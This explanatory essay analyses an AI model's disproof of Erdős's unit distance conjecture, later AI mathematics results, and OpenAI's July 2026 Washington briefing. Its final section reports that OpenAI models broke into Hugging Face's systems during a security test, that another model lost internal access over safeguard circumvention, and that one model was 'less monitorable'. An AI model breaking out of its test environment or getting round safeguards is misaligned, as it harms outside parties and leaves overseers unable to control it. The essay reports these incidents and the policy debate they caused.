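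Specialists knew this method well. According to the survey *Counting problems* (2022), it underlies most of the significant recent progress on torsion in class groups. Ellenberg and Venkatesh call the use of small split primes an old idea and credit Kannan Soundararajan and Philippe Michel with bringing it to their attention.

### Codes and sphere packings

In 1986 Hendrik Lenstra used infinite class field towers to construct error-correcting codes. A year later Simon Litsyn and Michael Tsfasman used lattices from such towers to pack spheres in high dimensions. These two constructions are the closest precedents for the geometry of the disproof.

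A simple code of this kind turns an algebraic integer into a word by recording its remainders modulo a list of prime ideals. For example, if 101 splits completely in a field of degree f, the field has f prime ideals of size 101. Each algebraic integer then gives a word of f symbols, each with 101 possible values. If the words of two different integers agree in many places, the difference between the integers is divisible by many of these ideals, so it must be large in some coordinate. Different integers from a limited window therefore give words that differ in many places, so a receiver can correct errors. Making the words longer without enlarging the alphabet requires raising the degree while keeping the prime ideals the same size.

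A sphere packing uses the lattice of algebraic integers directly. It relies on the same two properties as the disproof's step from a lattice to the plane: the points can't be too close together, and the bounded root discriminant keeps them from being too sparse.

Coding theorists had thus combined growing degree with primes of bounded size about forty years before the model did. But their problems are high-dimensional, whereas the disproof keeps only one coordinate of each lattice point. This can put different points arbitrarily close together, which is fine for counting unit distances but not for packing spheres. The disproof also uses the pigeonhole argument to get many vectors with absolute value 1 in every coordinate, which codes and packings don't need.

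### What the model added

The nine mathematicians found no paper that combines these ingredients to place points in the plane. The new step was to fix the primes and the size of the window, let the degree of the field grow, and then keep one coordinate.

Letting the degree grow was already a known idea. Victor Wang notes, in his remarks in the paper by Alon and colleagues, that it has been decisive in many problems over finite fields and in parts of number theory. Alon and colleagues also mention earlier uses of infinite sequences of number fields in combinatorics, including work on sets of lines that all meet at the same angle, but they found no precedent for unit distances.

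Earlier work on unit distances using number theory had instead supported Erdős's conjecture in special cases. OpenAI's rewritten version of the model's reasoning mentions theorems that limit the number of unit distances when the steps have bounded multiplicative rank. The rank is the number of independent steps that generate all the others by multiplication and division, apart from roots of unity. If it stays bounded, n points have at most n^(1+ε) unit distances for any fixed ε > 0 and large n. In Erdős's grid, the rank is the number of primes, about log n / log log n. In the simplified disproof, one prime has f mirror pairs of factors, so the rank can be as large as f, which grows in proportion to log n. This construction is therefore well outside the range of theorems about bounded rank.

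### Why a fixed field gives no hint

To explain why experts missed the step, Sawin starts with the most natural generalization of the grid, which replaces the Gaussian integers with the integers of another CM field K and lets the window grow. Mathematicians had already counted numbers of absolute value 1 in a fixed CM field, so this approach would have been familiar to them.

Let L be the totally real field inside K, and let f be its degree. We use every prime ideal of L that splits in K and has size below some large number X. The prime number theorem for ideals says that L has about X / log X prime ideals below X. About half of them split, which leaves X / (2 log X). Each one gives a choice between two mirror-image factors, so the number of products is about

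2^(X / (2 log X)).

Sorting these products into classes costs only a constant factor, because the field and its class number are fixed.

The number of points, n, has to be roughly the product of the sizes of the chosen prime ideals. Most of these sizes have a logarithm close to log X, so

log n ≈ (X / (2 log X)) × log X = X/2.

(Sawin's remarks have X here instead of X/2, which changes the constant in the result but not its form.) It follows that X is about 2 log n, and log X is about log log n for large n. The number of steps is therefore about

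2^(log n / log log n) = n^(log 2 / log log n).

This is Erdős's bound, with the same constant log 2, and the degree f has disappeared.

The largest terms that depend on the field come from the zeros of its zeta function. They have size about √X, which is larger than the effect of the class number, but they oscillate as X grows and give no field a consistent advantage.

The calculation fixes the field and lets X tend to infinity. The disproof takes the limits in the other order, where the prime number theorem gives no useful information.

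According to OpenAI's rewritten version of the model's reasoning, the model ran into the same obstacle. It tried a field of higher degree with the first s primes, got Erdős's rate of growth again, and remarked, "Degree has not helped yet." It next considered a single prime that splits completely in a field of growing degree. If the rewritten version preserves the original order, the model went directly from the calculation that would discourage an expert to the idea that avoids the obstacle. It still took much longer to turn this idea into a proof.

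### Which view the precedents favour

The precedents support Gowers and Bloom about the tools. The disproof contains no new theorem about number fields, and specialists in class groups or class field towers would have recognized most of its steps. The history of codes also makes the use of towers less surprising than it would seem from plane geometry alone. Someone who knew both Lenstra's codes and the unit distance problem would have had a model to follow.

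Sawin's calculation is the best support for Shankar's view. An expert could know every ingredient, try other number fields and still have a good reason to stop, because the obvious test shows no improvement.

Bloom's experience with the sum-product conjecture supports the same conclusion. He helped to find a disproof after OpenAI's announcement, and he told New Scientist, as Smithsonian magazine reports, that it surprised him because he had "thought about the problem quite a bit". Encouragement may partly explain the timing, since Bloom also said that people try harder once they know something might be possible. But the disproof needed comparatively little number theory, so a lack of technical tools can't easily explain why nobody had found it before.

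Most plausibly, the model made one important change to a known construction and used known theorems to complete the proof. The change is easy to state briefly, as Gowers would expect, but its value was hard to see in advance. Finding it was a form of originality, though a narrower one than inventing a new method.

### What would settle the question

The literature shows which ideas were available, but not how the model came to combine them. A full transcript might show the model recalling Lenstra's codes or the work of Hajir and colleagues just before it reached the plan. In the abridged and rewritten version that OpenAI released, the model writes that it knows no "ready-made theorem" for a construction from such a tower. This suggests that it was not copying a known argument, but the rewriting may have removed references or false starts. Even a full transcript could miss an influence from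 training that the model never put into words.

Researchers could measure that influence more directly by running a model whose training ended before May 2026 many times on OpenAI's original prompt. In half of the runs, they would also give it the papers on codes, towers and class groups. If the papers made success much more likely, finding the right literature was probably a large part of the difficulty. If they made little difference, either the harder part was seeing how to combine them, or the model already knew them well enough. To separate these two explanations, researchers would have to train a model without the papers, which would cost far more.

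Researchers could run a similar test on human experts to distinguish between the possible obstacles, using another conjecture whose disproof is still unpublished. They would randomly assign similar teams to three groups. The first would get only the question, the second would also be told that the conjecture is false, and the third would be told this and given the relevant papers. If knowing that the conjecture is false was enough for teams to succeed, belief in it was the main obstacle. If only the teams with the papers succeeded, specialization was the more likely cause. If all three groups failed where a model had succeeded, it would be much harder to argue that the model was merely more patient or better read.

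## What AI results since May 2026 say about these views

AI results since October seem to count against the view that the disproof came from a lucky fit between a model and one kind of problem. If that view were right, later successes should be few, and most should be counterexamples with short solutions. Results until August somewhat fit that pattern. But on 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 problems at once, most of them not counterexamples, and in November a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

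### The main results from July to November

The cycle double cover conjecture, from the 1970s, is that a network has a set of loops such that each connection lies on exactly two of them. On a cube, the borders of the six faces form such a set, because each edge borders exactly two faces. The conjecture excludes networks with a connection whose removal would split them in two, because no loop can contain such a connection.

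In July, OpenAI announced a proof that covers all the remaining networks, so the result is a theorem rather than a counterexample. The proof is short, though, and Scientific American found surprisingly little in it that was new. People prompted GPT-5.6 Sol to divide the work among up to 64 agents and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, guessed that language models would keep finding "easy" solutions to supposedly "hard" problems.

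The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture followed on 19 July. Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the conjecture in 1939. It concerns maps that move each point of space to a new position given by polynomials in its coordinates. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it magnifies volumes near each point. Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, no two points can land in the same place. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a map whose determinant is −2 everywhere but which sends three different points to the same place. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem to Alpöge. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the map is extremely quick to verify, but that brute force would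 be highly unlikely to find it.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* appeared at the start of August. At least five of the ten results are theorems that cover every case. One of them determines, in every dimension, the largest possible volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only lattice point inside it. At least three are examples or counterexamples, including the first known non-sofic group, a group that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate to arbitrary accuracy. An internal version of OpenAI's model Astra found the arguments. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalized each argument in Lean.

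OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of 8 September, like the unit distance disproof, shows that an example exists, in this case a flow that breaks down. But the search took considerable resources, and people chose the problem.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables so that a list of simple conditions all hold. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. Faster methods were known, but under the hypothesis every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0. In late October OpenAI published an algorithm that needs only 2^o(n) steps, so no such c exists. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's own algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The result closely resembles the unit distance disproof because one algorithm is enough to refute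 the hypothesis and, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*, researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

The Riemann hypothesis is a different kind of problem because no single example can prove it. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which governs how the primes are distributed, lie on a single line. A proof has to rule out zeros everywhere else in a strip around that line. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he had found a proof with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the next day. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than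 OpenAI's.

People did more to find the Riemann proof than to find the unit distance disproof in May. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarizes Alpöge's account that he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might work together. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The result is therefore strong evidence that AI can help prove very hard theorems, but the unit distance disproof is stronger evidence of what a model can do alone.

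### The October release as a sample

Famous results are a poor sample because companies choose which successes to publicize. After the August announcement, Willison (2026) noted that there was no news of how many other problems OpenAI had spent money on without solving. The Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get its ten results, which would be a success rate of 2%.

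The October release is much better evidence because OpenAI gave the number of attempts. Its model tried about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Leech and colleagues report the results as of 10 October. The counts marked "about" are calculated from their percentages.

| Outcome | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
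| Problems with a result | 372 | 9% of about 4,000 |
| Fully solved | about 234 | 63% of 372 |
| Solved in special cases | about 100 | 27% of 372 |
| Counterexamples | 78 | 21% of 372 |
| Complete Lean proof | about 156 | 42% of 372 |
| Proofs repaired | 14 | |
| Proofs withdrawn | 3 | |

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the release contained 722 manuscripts and that OpenAI withdrew the three faulty ones in less than a day. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The model therefore usually worked the way the earlier one had in May, without human steering or a large team of agents.

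Counterexamples make up 21% of the results, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models succeed mainly by finding them. Errors in the unchecked proofs are unlikely to change this. Even if all 78 counterexamples were among the 156 results with complete Lean proofs, they would make up only half of those results.

The titles in Fortnow's catalogue of part of the release, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), show a similar pattern. Seven of the 37 combinatorics entries announce a counterexample or the failure of an expected property. One of these refutes Sidorenko's conjecture, about how rarely a small network can occur inside a large one. The computer science entries include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been the basis for many results about the limits of approximation. A companion paper concerns Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a network so as to cut as many connections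 as possible. It shows that finding a better approximation than a well-known 1995 algorithm guarantees is NP-hard.

Some of the solutions are also long. In July Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to cover gaps with plausible filler. Eleven weeks later, the October release included a 199-page proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. By symmetry there are also none with real part between 0 and 1/8, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip where they could have been. Mathematicians had previously ruled them out only in a region at the strip's edges whose width shrinks towards zero. Up to smaller factors, the result limits the error in the predicted number of primes below x to x^(7/8), which is 10^14 when x is 10^16. The full Riemann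 hypothesis would lower that to 10^8.

The same paper rules out Siegel zeros, which had been one obstacle to finding the best unit-distance bound that Sawin's method can give. The release also includes a group of papers titled "Planar distinct distances and unit-distance bounds", so the bounds on u(n) from the summer may no longer be the best known.

The model may have done better on famous problems than on others. Leech and colleagues count results on 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. If OpenAI posed all 500, the model got results on 18% of them, compared with about 8% of the other problems. OpenAI may have used more computing on the famous ones, and it says that the zeta result did not come from its standard procedure. Still, the figures fit Sutherland's guess that some problems are easier than their reputations suggest.

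In May, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) described a system that had proved 44 of 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. That success rate is also about 9%, but conjectures about particular number sequences are usually much less important than the Unique Games Conjecture or questions about the zeros of the zeta function.

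### What the sample leaves open about counterexamples

The October figures do not rule out that refuting statements is easier for models than proving them. To test this, we would need to know how many of the 4,000 problems have a counterexample. If 200 do, the model found counterexamples for 39% of them but solved only about 8% of the other problems. If 800 do, the two rates are nearly the same. Nobody can know the number while most of the problems remain open.

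The count of 78 also depends on what we call a counterexample. One entry in the October release is a proof that "the Euclidean plane cannot be colored with five colors", which means that every colouring of the plane with five colours gives some two points at distance 1 the same colour. This can be seen as a theorem about all colourings or as the existence of an example, because an old result of Nicolaas de Bruijn and Erdős shows that it is equivalent to the existence of a finite set of points that needs at least six colours.

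The release also provides little evidence about the model OpenAI used in May, because newer models produced the later results. Those later results show that by October AI systems in general were not confined to one kind of problem, but they don't show whether the May model was lucky in its choice of problem.

### Gowers on proofs and disproofs

Gowers was relieved in May because the model had refuted Erdős's conjecture rather than proved it. He returned to this difference on 12 August, shortly after OpenAI's ten results, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026). He observed that models could also prove difficult statements, but that almost all of the most famous problems they had solved were settled by an example or counterexample.

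He did not think the logical form of a statement could explain this. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. The opposite claim is that, for every N, some odd number above N is not such a sum. Vinogradov's theorem gives an N for which that claim fails, which is formally a counterexample, though nobody would describe it that way. Whether an object counts as a counterexample also depends on what people expected. Gowers prefers to call the non-sofic group an example because he doubts that many experts strongly believed every group is sofic.

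His explanation, as in May, is that models combine wide knowledge with the ability to make many attempts. People might still be better at studying a problem deeply until they see the solution. He found some support for this in how experts react to AI proofs. They are amazed at first, but then often realize that a suitable specialist could have found the argument with a small hint.

The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports that Gowers calls the missing ability a "nose", a sense of whether an approach is getting anywhere. When he worked with GPT-5.6 Pro, it repeatedly wrote that it had reduced a question to a narrower one, without visible progress. He suggests that models cannot easily learn this sense from published papers, which contain "tidied up proofs that hide the thought processes of their discoverers".

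The unit distance disproof is a mixed case by this standard. According to Gowers, one way to find a counterexample is to try to prove that none exists and use what goes wrong. The Next Web lists this among the methods that require judgement about when to continue. Number fields first came up this way in OpenAI's rewritten chain of thought. But the model abandoned the right tower of fields when it first reached it, which someone with better judgement might not have done.

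Gowers added in August that the strongest theorems models had proved mostly fell short of their strongest counterexamples. That was a fair summary then, but it was out of date in less than eight weeks. The October result on the zeta function is a theorem, and so is the Riemann hypothesis. Gowers had written that his post would soon be of interest mainly as a record of early August.

He also said that a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would convince him that models had cleared the remaining hurdle. The problem is to find the largest number of points one can choose in an n-dimensional grid with three positions in each direction, with no three on a line (where lines wrap around at the edges). The solution improved enormously on the previous bounds with a method unlike anything Gowers had considered trying.

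It is unclear whether any AI proof has met this test. Leech and colleagues report that the October paper on the zeta function proves a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers survive a series of exclusions, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. The Riemann proof may contain a bigger surprise. It is 17 million lines long, more than a thousand times the length of the shorter Lean version of the unit distance proof, although machine-written code can be much longer than necessary. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Nobody can say how surprising the proof's main ideas are until someone can explain them.

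### Whether Gowers won his bet

Gowers bet in May that AI would soon solve many problems that mathematicians could not explain away as easier than expected. He has won.

Some of the later results are still easy to explain away. The cycle double cover proof was short and used known methods, and people simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in days. The result on the zeros of the zeta function is difficult to explain away, because generations of number theorists had tried almost every known method. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a strong partial result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. It is also difficult to explain away the October release's 62-page proof on Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients,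 whether it has a solution in fractions.

The word "many" in his bet leaves some room for argument, because the release contains far more results than mathematicians have had time to absorb. Experts may still find that some of the proofs needed only a short hint. Leech and colleagues judged at least three of the results to be of the highest theoretical interest, at the level of work that wins a Fields Medal.

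His condition that costs keep falling also held. Leech and colleagues estimate that the average October result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

His win does not show whether he or Shankar is right about the unit distance proof, which may have needed only a few hints even if later proofs needed many. But it does remove one reason for thinking the proof needed only a few, which was that models seemed able only to find counterexamples by trying many things.

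### Theory-building and the choice of questions

The October sample consists of questions people had already formulated. Much of mathematics is finding the right definitions and deciding what to ask, which a success rate on open problems does not measure.

The mathematician David Bessis made this point a month before the disproof. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), he describes what he considers his second-best theorem, whose proof takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are right. The preliminaries are even easier to prove, so a model given the theorem and its definitions as a problem would have started after most of the creative work was done. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a benchmark that addresses part of the difficulty by having mathematicians rate each problem's importance before any model solves it, though people choose those problems too.

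The October release contains some evidence of theory-building. Leech and colleagues found that four other papers in the release cite its paper on the zeta function. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem depends on two other new results from the release, one about elliptic curves and one about modularity, a link between equations and highly symmetric functions. The proof also avoids the step that had blocked earlier attempts, defining the whole numbers inside the fractions with a simple kind of formula. Proving new results in one paper and using them in another goes beyond searching for isolated answers. It is too early to know whether other mathematicians will adopt these tools, as they adopted those of Guth and Katz.

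The two results that Alpöge announced with Claude provide less of this. When Alpöge posted the Jacobian counterexample, Mathew told Roytburg that people could check that it was correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". The Riemann proof settles a far more important question but gives people even less to build on, apart from knowing that the statement is true.

Buzzard's testimony from July is the most direct evidence on the choice of questions. He said that people had tried to get machines to ask mathematical questions and that the results were "abysmal", because the questions were boring, obviously true or obviously false. He pointed out that landmarks such as the Riemann hypothesis are named after the people who posed them, not those who settled them. But he said this in the same interview in which he doubted that AI could write a long proof, so his view of AI's questions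 may be just as out of date.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* in October that language models can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human intervention. They expect mathematicians to concentrate on understanding, judgement and vision. This is a proposal for how the profession should change, not evidence that models lack these abilities. The Riemann proof is better evidence that human judgement still mattered in November, because Alpöge guided the search towards the setting where the argument worked.

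Researchers could directly test how well models choose questions compared with mathematicians. They could ask both to propose conjectures in the same field, mix the two sets, and have specialists rate them without knowing which came from models. A few years later, they could check which conjectures people had found worth working on.

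## The White House briefing of July 2026 and the model behind it

While mathematicians debated what the disproof showed about a model's abilities, OpenAI could use it in Washington to show what AI was good for. In late July the Trump administration was deciding how to review powerful models before release, mainly because people might use them to attack computer systems. The disproof made better publicity than skill at hacking because it threatened nobody, outside experts had confirmed it, and officials could appreciate the answer to a question from 1946 without following the proof.

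The planned review covered only cyber capabilities, so the disproof had no direct bearing on it. The result could matter only in the political debate about how long reviews should take, as an example of what the public might have to wait for.

### A voluntary review

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave several agencies 60 days to set up the review. The order calls for classified tests of advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and to work with officials on selecting trusted partners who will get it early.

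In the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. News reports often described them as a period before public release. The order also rules out using this section to require a licence or permit for new models.

An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the change "a minor win for the tech industry" in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He added that the industry still feared a voluntary system would become mandatory. Altman was lobbying against mandatory approval that week. He also planned to ask Congress for more money for AI testing at the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026).

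Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, a comparison with Anthropic's Mythos. Altman told his staff that this was not OpenAI's "preferred long term model" for releases, but the company complied with the voluntary request.

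The government had also used a stronger tool, export controls on Mythos, which forced Anthropic to disable the model for all users for two weeks. Kahn (2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic, on the same day that OpenAI announced it was holding back GPT-5.6, that it would relax these controls. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected to the new approach, warning that restricting access to the best American models could undercut Trump's own strategy (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

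OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July. Smillie (2026) reported in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* that Altman did not say what the changes were. The order created no approval for Altman to request in July, but his company had just delayed a model because officials asked it to.

### What Altman planned to show and ask for

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global public affairs, described the planned visit on 21 July, saying that Altman would discuss a new family of models, particularly how they would affect work (Claims Journal, *OpenAI’s Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models*, 2026). Lehane wanted a set process for getting leading models to cybersecurity specialists, including those in allied countries. He also pointed to competition from China, where the startup Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models.

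Five days later, The Next Web gave the disproof a much larger role, calling it the centrepiece of the pitch. It reported that Altman would also promote teams of AI agents for business tasks. OpenAI's legal, finance and recruiting departments already ran more than 85 percent of their AI work through agents. Altman would propose "knowledge per dollar" as a measure of AI's economic value and push for quick approval of the new model. OpenAI had already offered the government a five percent stake to ease political pressure.

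On the day Lehane spoke, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed unreleased one, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a security test. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed on the breach. The White House therefore knew about it before Altman arrived.

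### What happened at the meetings

Semafor reported that Altman would meet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that week, just before the order's 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft of the review process.

On Wednesday 29 July, Altman met senators from both parties. According to The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026), he said they had discussed the breach "a little bit" but that it was not the focus. Trump told reporters, "We're looking at controls," though he did not want to stop companies from building new models.

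The most detailed account of the presentations is OpenAI's own newsletter, *From Capability to Utility*. Altman, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and Noam Brown, one of the company's leading researchers, visited Congress, the White House and other parts of the executive branch, and met economists. They previewed OpenAI's newest models to show how one worker could oversee a team of agents on a large assignment.

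OpenAI writes in its newsletter that its audiences were excited by what the advances meant for science and mathematics. That fits The Next Web's forecast, but the newsletter doesn't mention the unit distance conjecture, so it doesn't confirm that the disproof was the centrepiece. A company newsletter is also weak evidence of what officials thought. Even by OpenAI's account, the audiences also demanded that the technology benefit workers and business owners.

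Axios reported on 2 August that Altman's main topic with the administration was Astra. He also discussed tools that would let the government "pace" AI development if it needed to, and wanted the government rather than any one company to control them. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that he supported legislation to slow AI development. This is compatible with asking for quick reviews, because a government could approve most models quickly and still keep the power to slow development in an emergency.

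In early August, OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* argued for a quick and predictable review. It mentioned the company's ten new mathematical results but not the May disproof. The newer results suited the argument better because OpenAI credited them to an internal version of Astra, the model it wanted to release.

### Whether one model did everything

According to The Next Web's summary, Altman would brief the White House on a single model that had solved the problem and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's statements about these events do not support that. OpenAI has not said in them that the model behind the disproof took part in the breach or that this model was Astra, and it has denied that Astra took part.

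The Next Web correctly identified the model that disproved the conjecture as one to which OpenAI had paused internal access. OpenAI said in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, that it had done so because of unwanted behaviour and had later restored limited access with new safeguards. But The Next Web also wrote that this model "went further" and carried out the breach, which OpenAI had not said. By the time the article appeared, OpenAI had attributed the breach to two models, but the article mentions only one.

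The two unreleased models were probably mistaken for one because OpenAI named neither, described both as very capable, and wrote about them on consecutive days. On 28 July it gave more detail about the model involved in the breach. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called it "an internal-only prototype" that it had never meant to release and had since deactivated.

The model behind the disproof, by contrast, was back in limited internal use on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach. OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. This suggests that the two models were different but does not prove it. OpenAI was describing internal use, not security tests, and it could have restored a model in June or early July and deactivated it after the breach.

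OpenAI said that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August. If Altman showed officials Astra, as Axios reported, then by OpenAI's account The Next Web was wrong to say he was presenting the model that hacked Hugging Face. The Next Web could not have known this in July.

Astra's relation to the other models is less clear. The May model might have been an early version of Astra, but OpenAI called it "an unreleased model" when it mentioned the disproof in its announcement of the ten results. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that "another internal model from the same family as Astra" had caused a security problem inside OpenAI during a separate test. It is unclear from that wording whether the unnamed model in the Hugging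 Face breach also belonged to the family.

In a 10 August letter published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), 29 House members asked Altman to identify each model in the breach by name and version, because reports had left it unclear whether there were two models or two versions of one. They also asked whether the models he was previewing came from the same family, which OpenAI's denial three days earlier had not answered.

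The answer affects how much weight officials should give the proof and the breach. If one model had done both and was awaiting release, they would have had to weigh its scientific value directly against its danger. If three different unreleased models were involved, the May proof and the breach are only indirect evidence of Astra's value and risks. Both would still show what OpenAI's methods could produce, and the breach would also raise questions about how the company tests its models.

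### The case for speed and the demands for disclosure

In *Keeping America out in front on AI*, OpenAI asked for defined criteria and timelines for reviews. It also asked for a central role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. The June order instead lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as covered, and does not list the Commerce Department among those he must consult on that decision.

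OpenAI's argument is strongest on predictability. In June, two companies faced different restrictions within weeks of each other, before the government had a settled process. OpenAI also argued that slow reviews would keep good tools from network defenders, and that China already had a national strategy. It wanted Congress to pass national standards so companies would not face different rules in each state.

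Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said the company should share far more about the breach so that others could learn from it. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, asked for a detailed transcript. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that OpenAI promised a technical report after its investigation but gave no date.

On 31 July, the day after Altman's planned meetings ended, Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked him for a briefing. In their letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026), they expressed concern that OpenAI's models had overcome the company's controls and that it had apparently failed to notice in time. They wanted to understand how companies could better secure their testing environments and tell the public more about them.

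Ogles and Ramirez did not ask OpenAI to delay Astra. Their request allowed for a quick review, provided that OpenAI disclosed what reviewers needed to know. They also shared OpenAI's concern that safety restrictions can prevent defenders from using models to investigate an attack.

The 29 House members who wrote on 10 August went further, asking OpenAI to publish its logs of the breach and answer 23 numbered questions within two weeks. They also called for hearings, a full investigation and federal safety rules. Neither House letter mentions mathematics. Other members had already introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that would let the government intervene if an advanced model escaped human control or threatened lives or critical infrastructure. Senator Chris Murphy wrote that the breach "should scare the hell out of everyone", as quoted in Transformer's *A secret AI framework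 won't work*.

### The secret framework and Astra's release

On 4 August the administration went over a draft of the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies, but had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Forlini (2026) noted in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration might have national security reasons or might not want input from outside experts.

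The secrecy makes it hard to tell whether OpenAI got the defined process it wanted. Three days after the meeting, Axios reported that companies still had questions about how long a review would take and who would have access to their models. Outsiders also could not check whether the government was applying the same standard to every company.

In August, OpenAI itself slowed Astra's development. It announced on the 7th that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, a level at which its own rules required stronger safeguards before development could continue at full speed. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. By 18 August the company had also paused some training and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

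Altman confirmed that the administration reviewed Astra in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He called the review "a productive process" and said of its voluntary status, "But we of course did it." He did not say how long it took or what officials found. Forlini (2026) reported on 1 September, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, that OpenAI had also decided to restrict access to those features.

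OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, five weeks after the Washington meetings. Altman had reportedly come to those meetings in July to ask for speed, but by the launch he had said in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* that he expected progress on alignment and safety to set the pace of future releases.

Six days after the launch, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman that a voluntary approach was not enough. Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that OpenAI had limited what independent investigators of the breach could see, and OpenAI's disclosure that Astra was "less monitorable". He asked why the company had released such a model only weeks after the breach, and called for mandatory independent audits.
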